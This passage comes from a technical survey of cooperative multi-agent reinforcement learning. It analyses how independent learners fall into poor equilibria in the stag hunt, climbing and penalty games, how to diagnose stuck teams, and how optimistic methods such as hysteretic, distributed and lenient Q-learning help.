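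Chen and colleagues give a second bound for the policies reached during training. It also requires positive values, and it applies when only the agent with the largest gain updates in each round, using exact gradients.

### The basin of attraction in the stag hunt

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) worked out how often a random start leads to the better equilibrium in the stag hunt, where each agent has its own payoff. If both hunters choose the stag, each gets *a*, and if both choose the hare, each gets *d*. If they differ, the one who chose the hare gets *b* and the other gets *c*, with *a* > *b* ≥ *d* > *c*. The hunters make the same choice in both pure equilibria, and they earn more when that choice is the stag.

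Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities of choosing the stag. The gradient of agent 1's payoff is

(a − b)θ₂ − (d − c)(1 − θ₂).

The first term is the gain from joining a partner who hunts the stag, and the second is the loss from hunting it alone. With ε defined by a − b = ε(d − c), agent 1's gradient is positive only when θ₂ exceeds 1/(1 + ε), and agent 2's only when θ₁ does. If both probabilities start below this threshold, both fall and the agents end up hunting the hare. If the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is 1 − 1/(1 + ε)², which is an upper bound on the chance that the agents learn to hunt the stag.

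The bound is loose, because one hopeful agent is rarely enough. Measure each probability by its distance above the threshold, with a negative sign if it is below. Each distance changes at a rate proportional to the other, so their sum grows in size while their difference shrinks. The agents reach the stag only if the sum starts out positive. For ε below 1, this happens with probability 2ε²/(1 + ε)². With a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1:

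| c | Threshold | Upper bound on reaching the stag | Exact chance | Restarts for a 95% chance, from the bound | Restarts, from the exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 85.7% | 27% | 4.1% | at least 10 | 72 |
| −20 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 0.41% | at least 33 | about 720 |
| −50 | 98.1% | 3.8% | 0.07% | at least 78 | about 4,000 |
| −100 | 99.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% | at least 153 | about 15,600 |

Tang and colleagues state that the number of restarts must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, and the exact calculation shows that it grows with 1/ε². Both results assume that agents adjust their probabilities directly. Tang and colleagues also ran PPO on these four games, with 10 seeds each. PPO rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as c fell. To address this, they train agents on randomly altered payoffs.

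Restarting a neural network may help even less than the table suggests, because its initial policy is often close to uniform. Every restart then begins near 50%, far below all four thresholds.

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, measured the cooperative equilibrium's basin of attraction in their own stag hunt. Ordinary policy gradient reached that equilibrium from 27.0% of a grid of 441 starting policies. Adding a term that accounts for how an agent's current policy will change its partner's next updates raised the share to 42.6%. A similar term for the agent's own future updates made no difference.

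### When a shared reward still sets the trap

Two-action games are much easier when the agents share a reward. Suppose the team earns K if both agents choose the ambitious action, L if both choose the safe one, and m if they differ, with K > L > m. Against a partner that picks each action half the time, the ambitious action averages (K + m)/2 and the safe one (L + m)/2. The ambitious action is better however low m is, so learners that start with uniform policies reach the better equilibrium.

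The threshold is now (L − m)/((L − m) + (K − m)), which is always below one half, so more than half of random starts lead to K. If the two hunters pooled their payoffs at c = −100, they would earn 8 for hunting the stag together, 2 for hunting the hare together and −97 for a mismatch. Their chance of reaching the stag would rise from 0.02% to about 53%. Tang and colleagues trace this pooling scheme to Peysakhovich and Lerer.

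Agents can still miss the better equilibrium if they start with unequal probabilities on the two actions. If K is 4, L is 1 and m is −5, the threshold is 0.4, so two agents that each start with a 30% chance of the ambitious action will settle on the safe one.

With a third action, learning can fail even from a uniform start. In the penalty game, B has the highest average payoff against a uniform partner when k is below −8, so the first gradient step favours B, as it did for value learners. The agents then play A and C less often, and B stays ahead. If each agent plays A and C with probability x each, A earns x(10 + k) and B earns 2(1 − 2x), so B leads by 2 − x(14 + k). With k below −8, this lead is positive for every x up to one third.

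When k is above −8, the agents first drop B and play A and C about equally often. This is a saddle point, where they earn 5 + k/2. Chance differences then lead them to settle on the same action, either A or C. With k = −7, the team earns 1.5 at the saddle, less than the 2 from the safe action, before it reaches 10.

Learners that start out leaning towards one corner can overcome a much larger penalty, but only if their partners rarely play the action for the opposite corner. At k = −100, if the partner plays A half the time, A has a higher expected payoff than B only when the partner plays C less than 4.1% of the time.

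The climbing game has a third action and unequal payoffs. Starting from uniform policies, gradient ascent first favours C and ends at (B, B), as value learners do.

More agents can set the trap with just two actions. Suppose a team of n earns 10 if everyone commits to a plan and 2 if nobody does, and that otherwise each agent that commits costs the team c. If every teammate commits with probability p, committing changes an agent's expected reward by

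p^(n−1) × (8 + cn) − c.

At p = 1/2, this equals 4 for two agents, whatever the value of c. It becomes negative when c exceeds 8 for three agents, 2 for four agents, and 0.016 for ten. The chance that everyone else commits halves with each extra teammate, but an agent that commits when any teammate does not still loses the full c.

### What an entropy term changes

Most policy-gradient implementations add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random. The bonus's weight, the temperature τ, changes the equilibria. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating language models, describes the result as a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent plays a softmax distribution over its actions' expected values, given the other agents' policies. If the temperature is high enough, there is only one such equilibrium, so the agents' initial policies no longer affect which equilibrium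 they can reach.

That single equilibrium need not be near the best joint action. For the climbing game, we can calculate it by repeatedly replacing each policy with the softmax response to the other. At τ = 10, the process ends at the same point whether the agents start at random or at the best pair, because high entropy makes even the best pair unstable. At that point, the row agent plays A 16% of the time, B 39% and C 45%, while the column agent plays them 13%, 29% and 57%. The team earns about 0.7 per step.

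At τ = 1, the outcome again depends on where the agents start. Agents that start at (A, A) stay there, while agents that start at random mostly end up at B and earn about 6.7. Gradually lowering the temperature from 10 to 1 does not help, because the agents already favour C and B at 10 and move to (B, B) as the temperature falls.

Garrido-Merchán reaches a similar conclusion for independent learners that never stop exploring. They settle on the equilibrium that a partner's mistakes hurt least, which is worth 3 instead of 4 in the paper's example, and neither more samples nor a larger network closes the gap. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the ordinary, risk-neutral learner spent most of its time at the worse equilibrium in a two-agent gridworld, even with exactly computed values.

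There is little recent evidence on entropy in larger tasks. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained independent PPO agents with an entropy weight of 0.01 on an Overcooked layout that forces the players to cooperate. The median final return over 25 seeds was zero, as it was for every variant with a correction term. They did not vary the entropy weight, so the experiment shows only that a commonly used weight was not enough.

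### What a centralised critic changes

Policy-gradient training can push agents away from A even when a centralised critic correctly values (A, A) at 11. Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018) show in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* that the policy gradient for one agent weights each of its actions by the joint value averaged over its teammates' current policies. If a teammate acts uniformly at random, the critic's correct values for A of 11, −30 and 0 average to −6.33, the same value an independent learner finds. MADDPG, a method with a central critic for continuous actions, samples the teammates' actions from a replay buffer, so it also averages over their past actions.

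Better joint information can make the updates more reliable. In methods such as HAPPO, each agent corrects the estimated advantage for the changes made by the agents that updated before it. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, show that the variance of this correction can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, it reached about a million. They clip the correction and prove convergence, but only to an approximate Nash equilibrium. At (B, B) in the climbing game, the first agent to update still has a teammate that plays B, so it gains nothing by switching, and the second agent is then in the same position.

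Wei and colleagues instead have each agent learn a distribution over joint actions, sample one, and carry out its own part. The temperature starts high and drops quickly during training. Entropy does help here, because a softmax over joint actions gives (A, A) the highest probability at any temperature, for example 26% at τ = 10. On a continuous game with a wide, low hill and a narrow, high one, their method found better joint actions than MADDPG.

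The approach has a problem that doesn't appear in a one-state game. Each agent must choose a joint action from its own observation, so agents that see different things may choose different joint actions. Agents may also disagree when two joint actions are equally good, as at the corners of the penalty game.

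## How to tell that a team is stuck, and why

When a team's return stops rising, the team may have found the best joint policy, settled at a worse equilibrium, or stalled at a point that is not an equilibrium. The learning curve looks the same in all three cases. Retraining some agents while the others stay fixed distinguishes the cases, and the training logs help explain what went wrong.

### Retrain one agent against frozen teammates

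The first check, which follows from the definition of an equilibrium, is to freeze every policy except one, train that agent until it stops improving, and repeat this for each agent.

If retraining one agent while its teammates stay frozen raises the team's return, the team was not at an equilibrium, and the largest such gain is a lower bound on the Nash gap. If no agent gains, the team is probably at an equilibrium, but retraining may have missed a better policy. Retraining each agent twice, once from its current policy and once from a new network, helps because small steps from the current policy may miss a better one far away. The frozen agents should also stop exploring, because a teammate that explores heavily can make even the best pair of actions in the climbing game fail the check.

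The table shows what the check finds at four cells of the climbing game, and what both agents could gain by switching together.

| Cell | Reward per step | Row agent alone gains | Column agent alone gains | Both together gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (B, B) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (B, C) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (C, C) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A stall is easy to mistake for an equilibrium, as with the reward of 6 per step that Zhao and colleagues report for HATRPO. If the team is playing (B, C), the column agent may take a long time to switch to B. The gradient of a softmax policy that chooses between B and C is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, where p is the probability of B, and p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.01. A stalled team needs longer training or more exploration, not the remedies for a poor equilibrium.

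### Retrain several agents together

Both (A, A) and (B, B) pass the first check, so the next step is to unfreeze two or more agents at once. If they find a higher return, the team can reach a better joint policy by changing that many agents' policies at the same time.

If the unfrozen agents are two independent learners that start again from random policies in the climbing game, they will probably return to (B, B), which doesn't show whether a better pair exists. A single controller that picks both agents' actions avoids this problem because it chooses among nine joint actions, one of which gives a reward of 11, and has no teammate's behaviour to average over.

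If a test finds no improvement, that result covers only groups of the size tested. In the earlier game of committing to a plan, if only two of three agents commit, the reward falls from 2 to 2 − 2c, where c is the penalty for each failed commitment. The reward reaches 10 only if all three commit. Testing every group soon takes a lot of computation, since a team of ten has 45 pairs and 120 trios. It makes sense to begin with agents that have to act at the same place and time, such as two robots that lift one box.

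### Compare the best record with the final policy

A quick check of the training logs can help distinguish failures of exploration from failures of learning. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compares the best experience an agent recorded with the average return of the policy it learned. A large gap means that the agent found good behaviour but failed to learn it. If the gap is small and the return is still below what the task allows, exploration is the limit. In Berseth's single-agent experiments, the best experience was two to three times as good as the learned policy, and adding exploration bonuses or larger networks widened the gap. In a team, a large gap can also arise because each agent may have rated its part of a good joint action by an average over its teammates' worse choices.

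The comparison should also include the best saved copy of the policies. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how policies repeatedly improve, deteriorate and recover during training, so the last one may be worse than an earlier one. If an earlier copy averages well above the final policy, the team learned the better behaviour and lost it. If a single episode is far better than any saved copy, the team found a better behaviour but never learned to repeat it. Some published scores don't show whether a team lost a better behaviour. For example, Papoudakis and colleagues report the return at the evaluation point where the average over five runs was highest, so a method keeps its peak score even if its teams later get worse.

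It is also sometimes better to record the best reward for a single step than the best return for a whole episode. Suppose a team in the 25-step climbing game plays (B, B) on every step but one, when both agents happen to play A. That episode earns 179, only slightly more than the usual 175, although a team that always played (A, A) would earn 275.

Noise causes the opposite error. Berseth's simplest measure replays the best recorded sequence of actions, but the replay is sure to earn the recorded return only if the environment is deterministic. In the version of the climbing game where (B, B) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, about one in 490 episodes of playing (B, B) earns 280 or more, which is more than the best pair earns. Averaging the return over many replays of the recorded actions filters out these lucky episodes.

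### Look at each run separately

An average over runs can hide where individual runs ended. The average is 6 per step if half the runs end at 7 and half at 5, but also if one run ends at 11 and five runs end at 5.

In the climbing results of Papoudakis and colleagues, MAPPO had the same average as VDN. VDN's teams probably ended at three different rewards, but MAPPO's spread was zero, so every MAPPO team earned 7 per step. By the same reasoning, MADDPG's 170 ± 10 means that four teams earned 7 and one earned 6. The last team was probably stalled at (B, C), and retraining the column agent would have shown this.

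If the runs end at very different returns, the outcome depends on the starting policies or on chance, and restarts may be enough. If all runs end at the same low return, the algorithm probably converges to it from most starting points, but five runs are weak evidence of this. A method that succeeds in 10% of runs fails in all five 59% of the time, and one that succeeds in 45% of runs still fails in all five about one time in twenty.

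### Train a joint-action learner on a smaller copy

The last check is to build a copy of the task small enough for a single learner to store a value for every joint action, then train both that learner and the ordinary team on it. If the joint-action learner does clearly better, the copy has a good joint policy that the agents miss when they learn separately. If both do badly, better behaviour may be hard to find or may not exist.

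The joint-action learner must choose every agent's action, because Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners, which each chose only their own, could stay at (B, B).

The copy has to be small because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions in each state. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) face the same growth in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* because their algorithm also learns values for joint actions. For larger teams they use a graph-based approximation, which achieves somewhat lower returns.

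When making a smaller copy of the task, it is safer to shrink the map, the episode length or the number of objects than the number of agents. In the game where agents commit to a plan, a large enough penalty traps four agents that start from uniform policies but never two, so a two-agent copy would not show the problem. Removing the penalty for failed attempts may also remove the trap.

### Never found, or found and abandoned

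Which remedy to use depends mostly on whether the team never tried the better joint action or tried it and then learned to avoid it.

In the climbing game, a team repeatedly plays the best pair of actions, (A, A), and still abandons it. Agents that choose actions uniformly at random play (A, A) in one step out of nine, or nearly three times per 25-step episode on average, and only 5% of episodes miss it altogether. Even a team that has settled on (B, B), with each agent exploring 10% of the time, plays (A, A) about once in 900 steps, or once in 36 episodes.

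*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) distinguishes learners that rate an action by its average return from learners that rate it by its maximum return. A high maximum with a low average, such as 11 and −6.33 for the row agent's A, suggests that the team found the action and abandoned it. Noise can produce the same pattern, since the maximum for B is 14 in the noisy version of the game.

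Suppose five agents have five actions each and only one joint action gives a high reward. If they choose uniformly at random, they play it once in 3,125 steps on average, and they need about 9,400 steps for a 95% chance of playing it at least once. If all five first settle on other actions and then each explore 10% of the time, each agent plays its part of the good joint action 2% of the time, so all five do so together about once in 312 million steps. In practice, the team can find the good joint action only early in training, and it can easily miss it if the random phase is short.

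A longer random phase changes the diagnosis but may not solve the problem. Papoudakis and colleagues gave their value-based methods 250,000 steps on the matrix games, and uniform play over that many steps would hit the good joint action about 80 times. The agents would then have found it, but if failed attempts are penalized, they could still abandon it for the same reason as in the climbing game.

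If the team found the better action and abandoned it, the learner needs optimism about teammates, since more exploration alone mostly produces more of the same data. If the team never found the action, exploration bonuses address the problem, whereas optimism about teammates doesn't help because the highest return on record is still low. Nobody can list every joint action in a large task, but a log of joint events, such as two agents lifting the same box, usually shows which case applies.

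### Choosing test tasks that contain the trap

A task that requires cooperation may not penalize agents for attempting it alone. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food items, some of which several agents must load together. The standard version has no penalty for a failed attempt. Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine algorithms on a small map where two agents had to load every item together, and six of them, including independent Q-learning, earned the maximum return. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses a foraging task where both agents must load at the same moment, but it adds a penalty based on episode length, which mainly encourages speed. Foraging resembles the climbing game only if agents lose reward when a joint attempt fails.

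Predator-prey tasks usually penalize the team when one predator attempts a capture alone. Suppose two predators stand next to a prey, a joint capture earns the team R, and a lone attempt loses it P. If its partner attempts a capture with probability q, a predator that attempts one instead of holding back changes the expected reward by q(R + 2P) − P, which is positive when q exceeds P/(R + 2P). Zhang and colleagues used R = 10 and found that VDN learned the best joint policy with P = 2 but failed with P = 4. The thresholds for q are 14% and 22%, respectively. If each predator has six actions (four moves, waiting and capturing), a random partner attempts a capture 17% of the time, so attempting one raises the expected reward when P = 2 and lowers it when P = 4.

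By this rough measure, the trap is much weaker in some tasks than in others. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) uses eight predators with R = 10 and P = 2 to produce relative overgeneralization, which again gives a threshold of 14%. The Pursuit task described in *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a joint capture and −1 for a lone attempt, so its threshold is higher, at 33%.

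Palmer and colleagues built the climbing game into a grid world where two firefighters must coordinate to put out a fire, and each makes one choice it cannot take back. Independent learners with existing optimistic methods mostly reached the better joint policies when the agents could see each other while choosing, but settled on worse ones when they could not. Letting agents observe each other's choices is therefore another way to test whether uncertainty about teammates is holding a team back.

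Many popular benchmarks may not trap teams in suboptimal equilibria. Papoudakis and colleagues classify tasks by their main difficulty, and suboptimal equilibria are the main difficulty only in the matrix games. In their StarCraft battles it is the large number of actions, and in their warehouse task it is sparse reward, since robots earn something only for a completed delivery. A task can still have other difficulties. For example, in a navigation task where one agent must tell another its goal, they mention a poor local optimum with a return of about −17, while the best methods reached about −11.

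Recent critiques of benchmarks concern teams that are brittle rather than stuck. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) trained four agents to predict one another's actions. Agents that received no observations scored about 9, while agents with observations and memory scored nearly 10, because all of them could settle on fixed habits that were easy to predict. When the researchers replaced two of the four with agents that followed fixed policies, the score of the agents with memory fell from 9.97 to 4.80. These teams weren't stuck, since they were near the best return with their own partners.

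*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. Memory improved returns in only 16 of them, and the only suite in which every scenario met all the criteria for memory and coordination was a set of three small navigation tasks. One of the paper's measures is how much an agent's action reveals about a teammate's action at the same moment, beyond what their observations explain. In the climbing game, this measure is zero whether two agents always play (A, A) or always play (B, B), so it can show how a team coordinates but not whether a better joint policy exists.

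A direct way to test a benchmark is to vary the penalty for failure. When Tao and colleagues raised the penalty step by step in their predator-prey task, Weighted QMIX succeeded only at moderate values, and ResQ's results fluctuated. Researchers can run the same experiment on their own tasks. If a team learns the joint action when the penalty is lowered, and stops attempting it when the original penalty is restored, the penalty is driving the agents away.

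## Optimistic updates for value learners

A team that finds the best joint action and then abandons it needs to weigh its rewards differently. Optimistic value learners use Q-learning but give low rewards less weight. They assume that a low reward is more likely due to a teammate's mistake than to chance, so they make errors when rewards are noisy.

### Keeping only the increases

Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, never lowers an estimate. After agent i takes action a_i in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, it sets

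Q_i(s, a_i) ← max { Q_i(s, a_i), r + γ max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′) }

In the climbing game, if the estimates start at the lowest possible reward and the agents play every cell at least once, each estimate ends up at the highest payoff in its row or column, no matter how often the teammate explores.

This rule alone leaves the two corners of the penalty game tied, so Lauer and Riedmiller let an agent change its choice only when another action has a strictly higher estimate. In a one-state game with fixed rewards, both agents' highest estimate is the best reward the team has received so far. If the team plays (A, A) before (C, C), both agents switch to A at once. A later reward of 10 for (C, C) only ties with the estimate for A, so neither agent changes its choice.

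Matignon and colleagues report Lauer and Riedmiller's proof that the method finds an optimal joint policy in any shared-reward game with deterministic rewards and transitions. An action's estimate cannot rise above the best return the action can lead to, and it never falls once the teammates' matching actions have produced that return. The team still has to find the best joint action by chance.

In experiments by Matignon and colleagues, distributed Q-learning found the best pair in all 500 trials of the climbing game and all 500 trials of the penalty game with k = −100. It also succeeded every time in penalty games with up to five agents. In Boutilier's two-stage game with a mismatch penalty of −100, it took the better route in every trial, while independent Q-learning did so in 6% of trials. Its agents explored at a constant rate, so it needed no carefully tuned exploration schedule.

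### A lower learning rate for losses

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lowers estimates too, but slowly. With δ = r + γ max_a′ Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a_i), the update is

Q_i(s, a_i) ← Q_i(s, a_i) + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Q_i(s, a_i) + βδ if δ < 0,

where β is smaller than α. Setting β = α gives ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 0 the estimates never fall.

If the teammate's behaviour stays the same, an estimate settles where the gains and losses balance, that is, where α times the average gain equals β times the average loss. Take the row agent's action A in the climbing game against a uniform teammate, and write ρ for β/α. If the resting value q lies between 0 and 11, the payoff of 11 pulls it up by 11 − q, while the payoffs of −30 and 0 pull it down by q + 30 and q. So

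11 − q = ρ(2q + 30), which gives q = (11 − 30ρ) / (1 + 2ρ).

The same reasoning gives 5/(1 + 2ρ) for C, so A overtakes C when ρ falls below 0.2. B's value is already lower than C's by then. The column agent needs more optimism because C also gives it a reward of 6 when the row agent plays B. Its resting value for C is (6 + 5ρ)/(1 + 2ρ), and A overtakes C only when ρ is below 1/7 (about 0.14).

| β/α | Row A | Row B | Row C | Column A | Column B | Column C |
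|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 3.18 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 0.71 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5.42 |
| 0.01 | 10.49 | 6.63 | 4.90 | 10.49 | 6.57 | 5.93 |

The thresholds depend on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a mismatch were P instead of 30, the row agent would need ρ below 6/P and the column agent ρ below 5/(P + 5). At P = 100, these limits are 0.06 and about 0.048. A ratio that works on one task can therefore fail on another with a larger penalty.

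They also assume that the teammate is still trying every action. If it has settled on B and explores 10% of the time, it plays A once in 30 steps, and the row agent's value for A ends up above its value for B only when ρ is below about 0.004. Optimism is far more effective early in training than after the team has settled. A ratio of 0.1 would not get a team out of (B, B), although it would probably have kept the team from getting there.

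Matignon and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, and their hysteretic learners found the best pair of actions in all 500 trials of the climbing game. The researchers also had to reduce exploration gradually, because a hysteretic learner still responds slowly to its teammates' random actions.

### When luck looks like good teamwork

In the noisy version of the climbing game, (B, B) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. If both agents have settled on B, a hysteretic learner's estimate q converges to the point where 14 − q = ρq, so q = 14/(1 + ρ). This exceeds 11, the payoff of (A, A), whenever ρ is below 3/11 (about 0.27). Every ratio low enough to make A look best to both agents in the game with fixed payoffs is therefore also low enough to make them value (B, B) above (A, A) in the noisy game. At ρ = 0.1, they value (B, B) at 12.7, although it pays 7 on average.

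The team can still find the best pair because its early choices depend on how each action performs while the teammate's actions vary. Against a teammate that chooses uniformly at random, B often earns the row agent −30 as well as 14. Recalculating the resting values for this case shows that both agents rate A highest when ρ is between about 0.073 and 0.143. Below that range the row agent prefers B because of the 14, and above it the column agent prefers C.

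A ratio of 0.1 falls just inside this window. The row agent's resting values are 6.67 for A and 6.13 for B, and with α = 0.1 a single reward of 14 raises its estimate for B by about 0.8, more than the gap between the two values. Hysteretic learners with this ratio should therefore succeed often but not always. In trials by Matignon and colleagues, these learners found the best pair 82% of the time.

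In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) tuned each method separately for each game, and their results also fit the calculation. For hysteretic learning, the tuned ratio was 0.001 in the fixed climbing game, with success in all 10,000 runs, and 0.1 in the version with the random reward, with success in 75%.

Distributed Q-learning does worse because a single chance reward of 14 permanently fixes B's estimate. It found the best pair in only 7% of Matignon and colleagues' trials and 28% of Wei and Luke's runs.

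Optimism can harm a team that would have learned the better choice without it. Matignon and colleagues changed the safe reward in Boutilier's game from 7 to either 14 or 0 at random. With no penalty for a mismatch, independent Q-learners took the better route in every trial, while distributed Q-learners always took the safe reward, which they valued at 14. With a penalty of −100, hysteretic learners did best, but they took the better route only 39% of the time, compared with 12% for independent learners and 0% for distributed learners.

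Kapetanakis and Kudenko, who proposed the noisy version of the climbing game, also made one in which all nine rewards are random. The averages stay the same, but the reward for (A, A) is 10 or 12, for (B, C) 12 or 0, for (C, C) 10 or 0, and for (A, C) 8 or −8. The column agent's best rewards from C are about as high as its best from A, and its losses from C are much smaller. Against a uniform teammate, its estimate for C settles above its estimate for A at every ratio of the two learning rates, so no choice of β fixes the first step. Hysteretic learning never succeeded in the trials of Matignon and colleagues, and it succeeded in 26% of Wei and Luke's runs.

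### Lenience that wears off

Early in training, low rewards mostly result from teammates' exploration, but this becomes less true later. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) therefore proposes that agents ignore most low rewards early and fewer as they learn. Each action has its own temperature, which falls slightly each time the agent chooses it. A reward above the action's current value estimate always raises the estimate, while a reward below it lowers the estimate only with a probability that grows as the temperature falls.

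The version of Wei and Luke starts every temperature T at 50 and multiplies it by 0.995 at each use. It lets a low reward count with probability

1 − exp(−1 / (θT)),

where θ sets how long the lenience lasts. With θ = 1, an action accepts 2% of low rewards at first, 39% after about 640 uses and 86% after about 920. On average, accepting a loss with probability p has the same effect as a hysteretic ratio of p. A lenient learner therefore behaves like a hysteretic one whose ratio rises gradually from nearly 0 to 1.

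Cooling each action separately helps in the noisy climbing games. Panait and colleagues describe a run on the version where every reward is random. Both agents first valued B at 14, its lucky payoff, so they chose it often. B cooled, low rewards began to count, and its estimate fell. The agents then tried other actions. A was still warm, so its high rewards raised its estimate while most of its penalties did not count. Both agents moved to A, and by the end they valued it accurately. Over 7,500 plays, 93.5% of runs ended at the best pair. A fixed ratio treats an action tried a thousand times the same as one tried ten times, so it cannot become less optimistic about B while staying as optimistic about A.

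In Wei and Luke's tuning, the best amount of lenience also depended on how noisy the rewards were. The best θ was 10 million for the climbing game with fixed rewards, 1,000 when only the reward for (B, B) was random, and 10 when every reward was random. With θ at 10 million, a learner ignores at least 99% of low rewards for roughly the first 3,000 uses of an action, which is safe only when no action gets a high reward by chance.

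Lenient agents can find the best pair of actions and then lose it. In one run on the fully random game, Wei and Luke's agents valued A highest at around step 2,000, but they were still exploring and had little lenience left, so the resulting penalties drove both to C. Wei and Luke therefore make agents stop exploring once their average temperature falls below 2. This reduces such losses but does not prevent them, because one agent may stop exploring before the other.

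The starting estimates also matter because, if they are too high, every reward falls below them and lenient agents ignore it. In the climbing game, Wei and Luke saw success drop quickly once the starting estimates went above 10. Starting at the lowest possible reward is safer but requires knowing what that reward is.

In a task with many states, agents visit the early states most often, so those states would cool before good estimates from later states reached them. Wei and Luke's method therefore mixes a tenth of the next state's average temperature into the current state's after each step. It found a policy that acts optimally from the start more reliably than the other methods, and was among the best by that measure in 11 of their 12 games.

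Random state transitions mislead optimistic learners just as random rewards do. In one of Wei and Luke's games, relative overgeneralization arises only through random transitions. Lenient learning succeeded in 73% of runs and ordinary Q-learning, which has no optimism, in 53%. Hysteretic and distributed Q-learning, whose optimism never fades, succeeded in 27% and 23%.

### Optimism in the choice of action

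Another approach leaves the estimates alone and is optimistic only when the agent picks an action. Claus and Boutilier tried this with joint-action learners. They compared three ways of rating an action before applying Boltzmann exploration:

- Optimistic Boltzmann rates an action by the highest value in its row or column, MaxQ(a_i).
- Weighted optimistic Boltzmann multiplies MaxQ(a_i) by the observed probability that the teammate plays the matching action.
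- The combined rule takes ρ MaxQ(a_i) + (1 − ρ) EV(a_i), where EV is the average over the teammate's observed behaviour, and ρ was 0.5 in their experiment.

Optimistic Boltzmann did badly on the penalty game with k = −10. It rates both corner actions 10, so the agents often chose different corners. The weighted and combined rules both reached a best corner every time because they account for the teammate's behavior, and the combined rule earned more reward during learning. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary.

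The climbing game is harder for the combined rule. Against a uniform teammate, a weight of 0.5 gives the row agent 2.33 for A and 3.33 for C, so it still starts with C. A ranks first only when the weight exceeds 4/7 for the row agent and 2/3 for the column agent. The weighted rule ranks A first, at 3.67 for both agents. But if the teammate plays only A and B, the row agent prefers A under this rule only when the teammate plays it more than 39% of the time, compared with 73% without optimism, so a team settled on (B, B) would still stay there.

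Independent learners cannot see which cell they are in, so they need a different signal. The frequency maximum Q heuristic (FMQ), which Kapetanakis and Kudenko proposed in 2002, uses how often an action has produced its best reward. It rates action a by

Q(a) + c × F(a) × R_max(a),

where R_max(a) is the highest reward a has earned, F(a) is the share of plays of a that earned it, and c is a weight. Against a uniform teammate in the climbing game, A's bonus is 11c/3, and A comes out ahead once c exceeds 4 for the row agent and 6 for the column agent. The default in Wei and Luke's comparison was 10.

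The frequency term largely cancels the effect of a lucky reward. If (B, B) gives 14 half the time, B earns its best reward half as often, and the ratings don't change because 14 × 1/6 equals 7 × 1/3. In the fully random game, however, A earns its best reward of 12 in only a sixth of plays. The column agent's C does too, and C's average is much higher, so the column agent prefers C at any c. FMQ's results fit this pattern, as it succeeded in nearly all of Wei and Luke's runs on the first two games and in 39% on the third.

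Matignon and colleagues developed a recursive version of FMQ that sets an action's rating between its average and its best reward, according to how often the best reward occurs. It updates its estimate of that frequency slowly, so one exploring teammate barely affects the estimate, and the agents can keep exploring at a constant rate. This version works only in games with one state. SOoN (Swing between Optimistic or Neutral) extends the idea to games with many states.

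The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at the best pair. In each cell, the first figure comes from Matignon and colleagues, who ran 500 trials per entry, and the second from Wei and Luke, who ran 10,000. A dash means the study gives no result for that method on that game.

| Method | Climbing game | (B, B) random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 16 / 17 | – / 18 | – / 18 |
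| Distributed Q-learning | 100 / 100 | 7 / 28 | – / 39 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 / 100 | 82 / 75 | 0 / 26 |
| FMQ | – / 100 | – / 99 | – / 39 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 / – | 100 / – | 58 / – |
| SOoN | – / 100 | – / 100 | – / 87 |
| Lenient learning | – / 100 | – / 99 | – / 90 |

When rewards are fixed, any of these methods lets agents escape the trap. The methods that still work when rewards are noisy track how often an action's good results recur, or how often an agent has tried the action. Both studies tuned the settings to the game, so the figures show each method at its best. A user who doesn't know the best joint action in advance can't tune the settings this way.

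The difference is larger with more agents. In the larger-team penalty game with a random reward for the safe equilibrium, hysteretic learners succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents, 14% with four and 56% with five. Recursive FMQ succeeded in more than 90% at every team size, and distributed Q-learning never succeeded.

### Overestimation in larger tasks

Large tasks need neural networks, whose estimates contain approximation errors. Ordinary Q-learning already tends to overestimate values, because the maximum in its target favors actions whose estimates are too high. Optimistic updates make this worse, because they apply upward errors at the full learning rate and correct them slowly.

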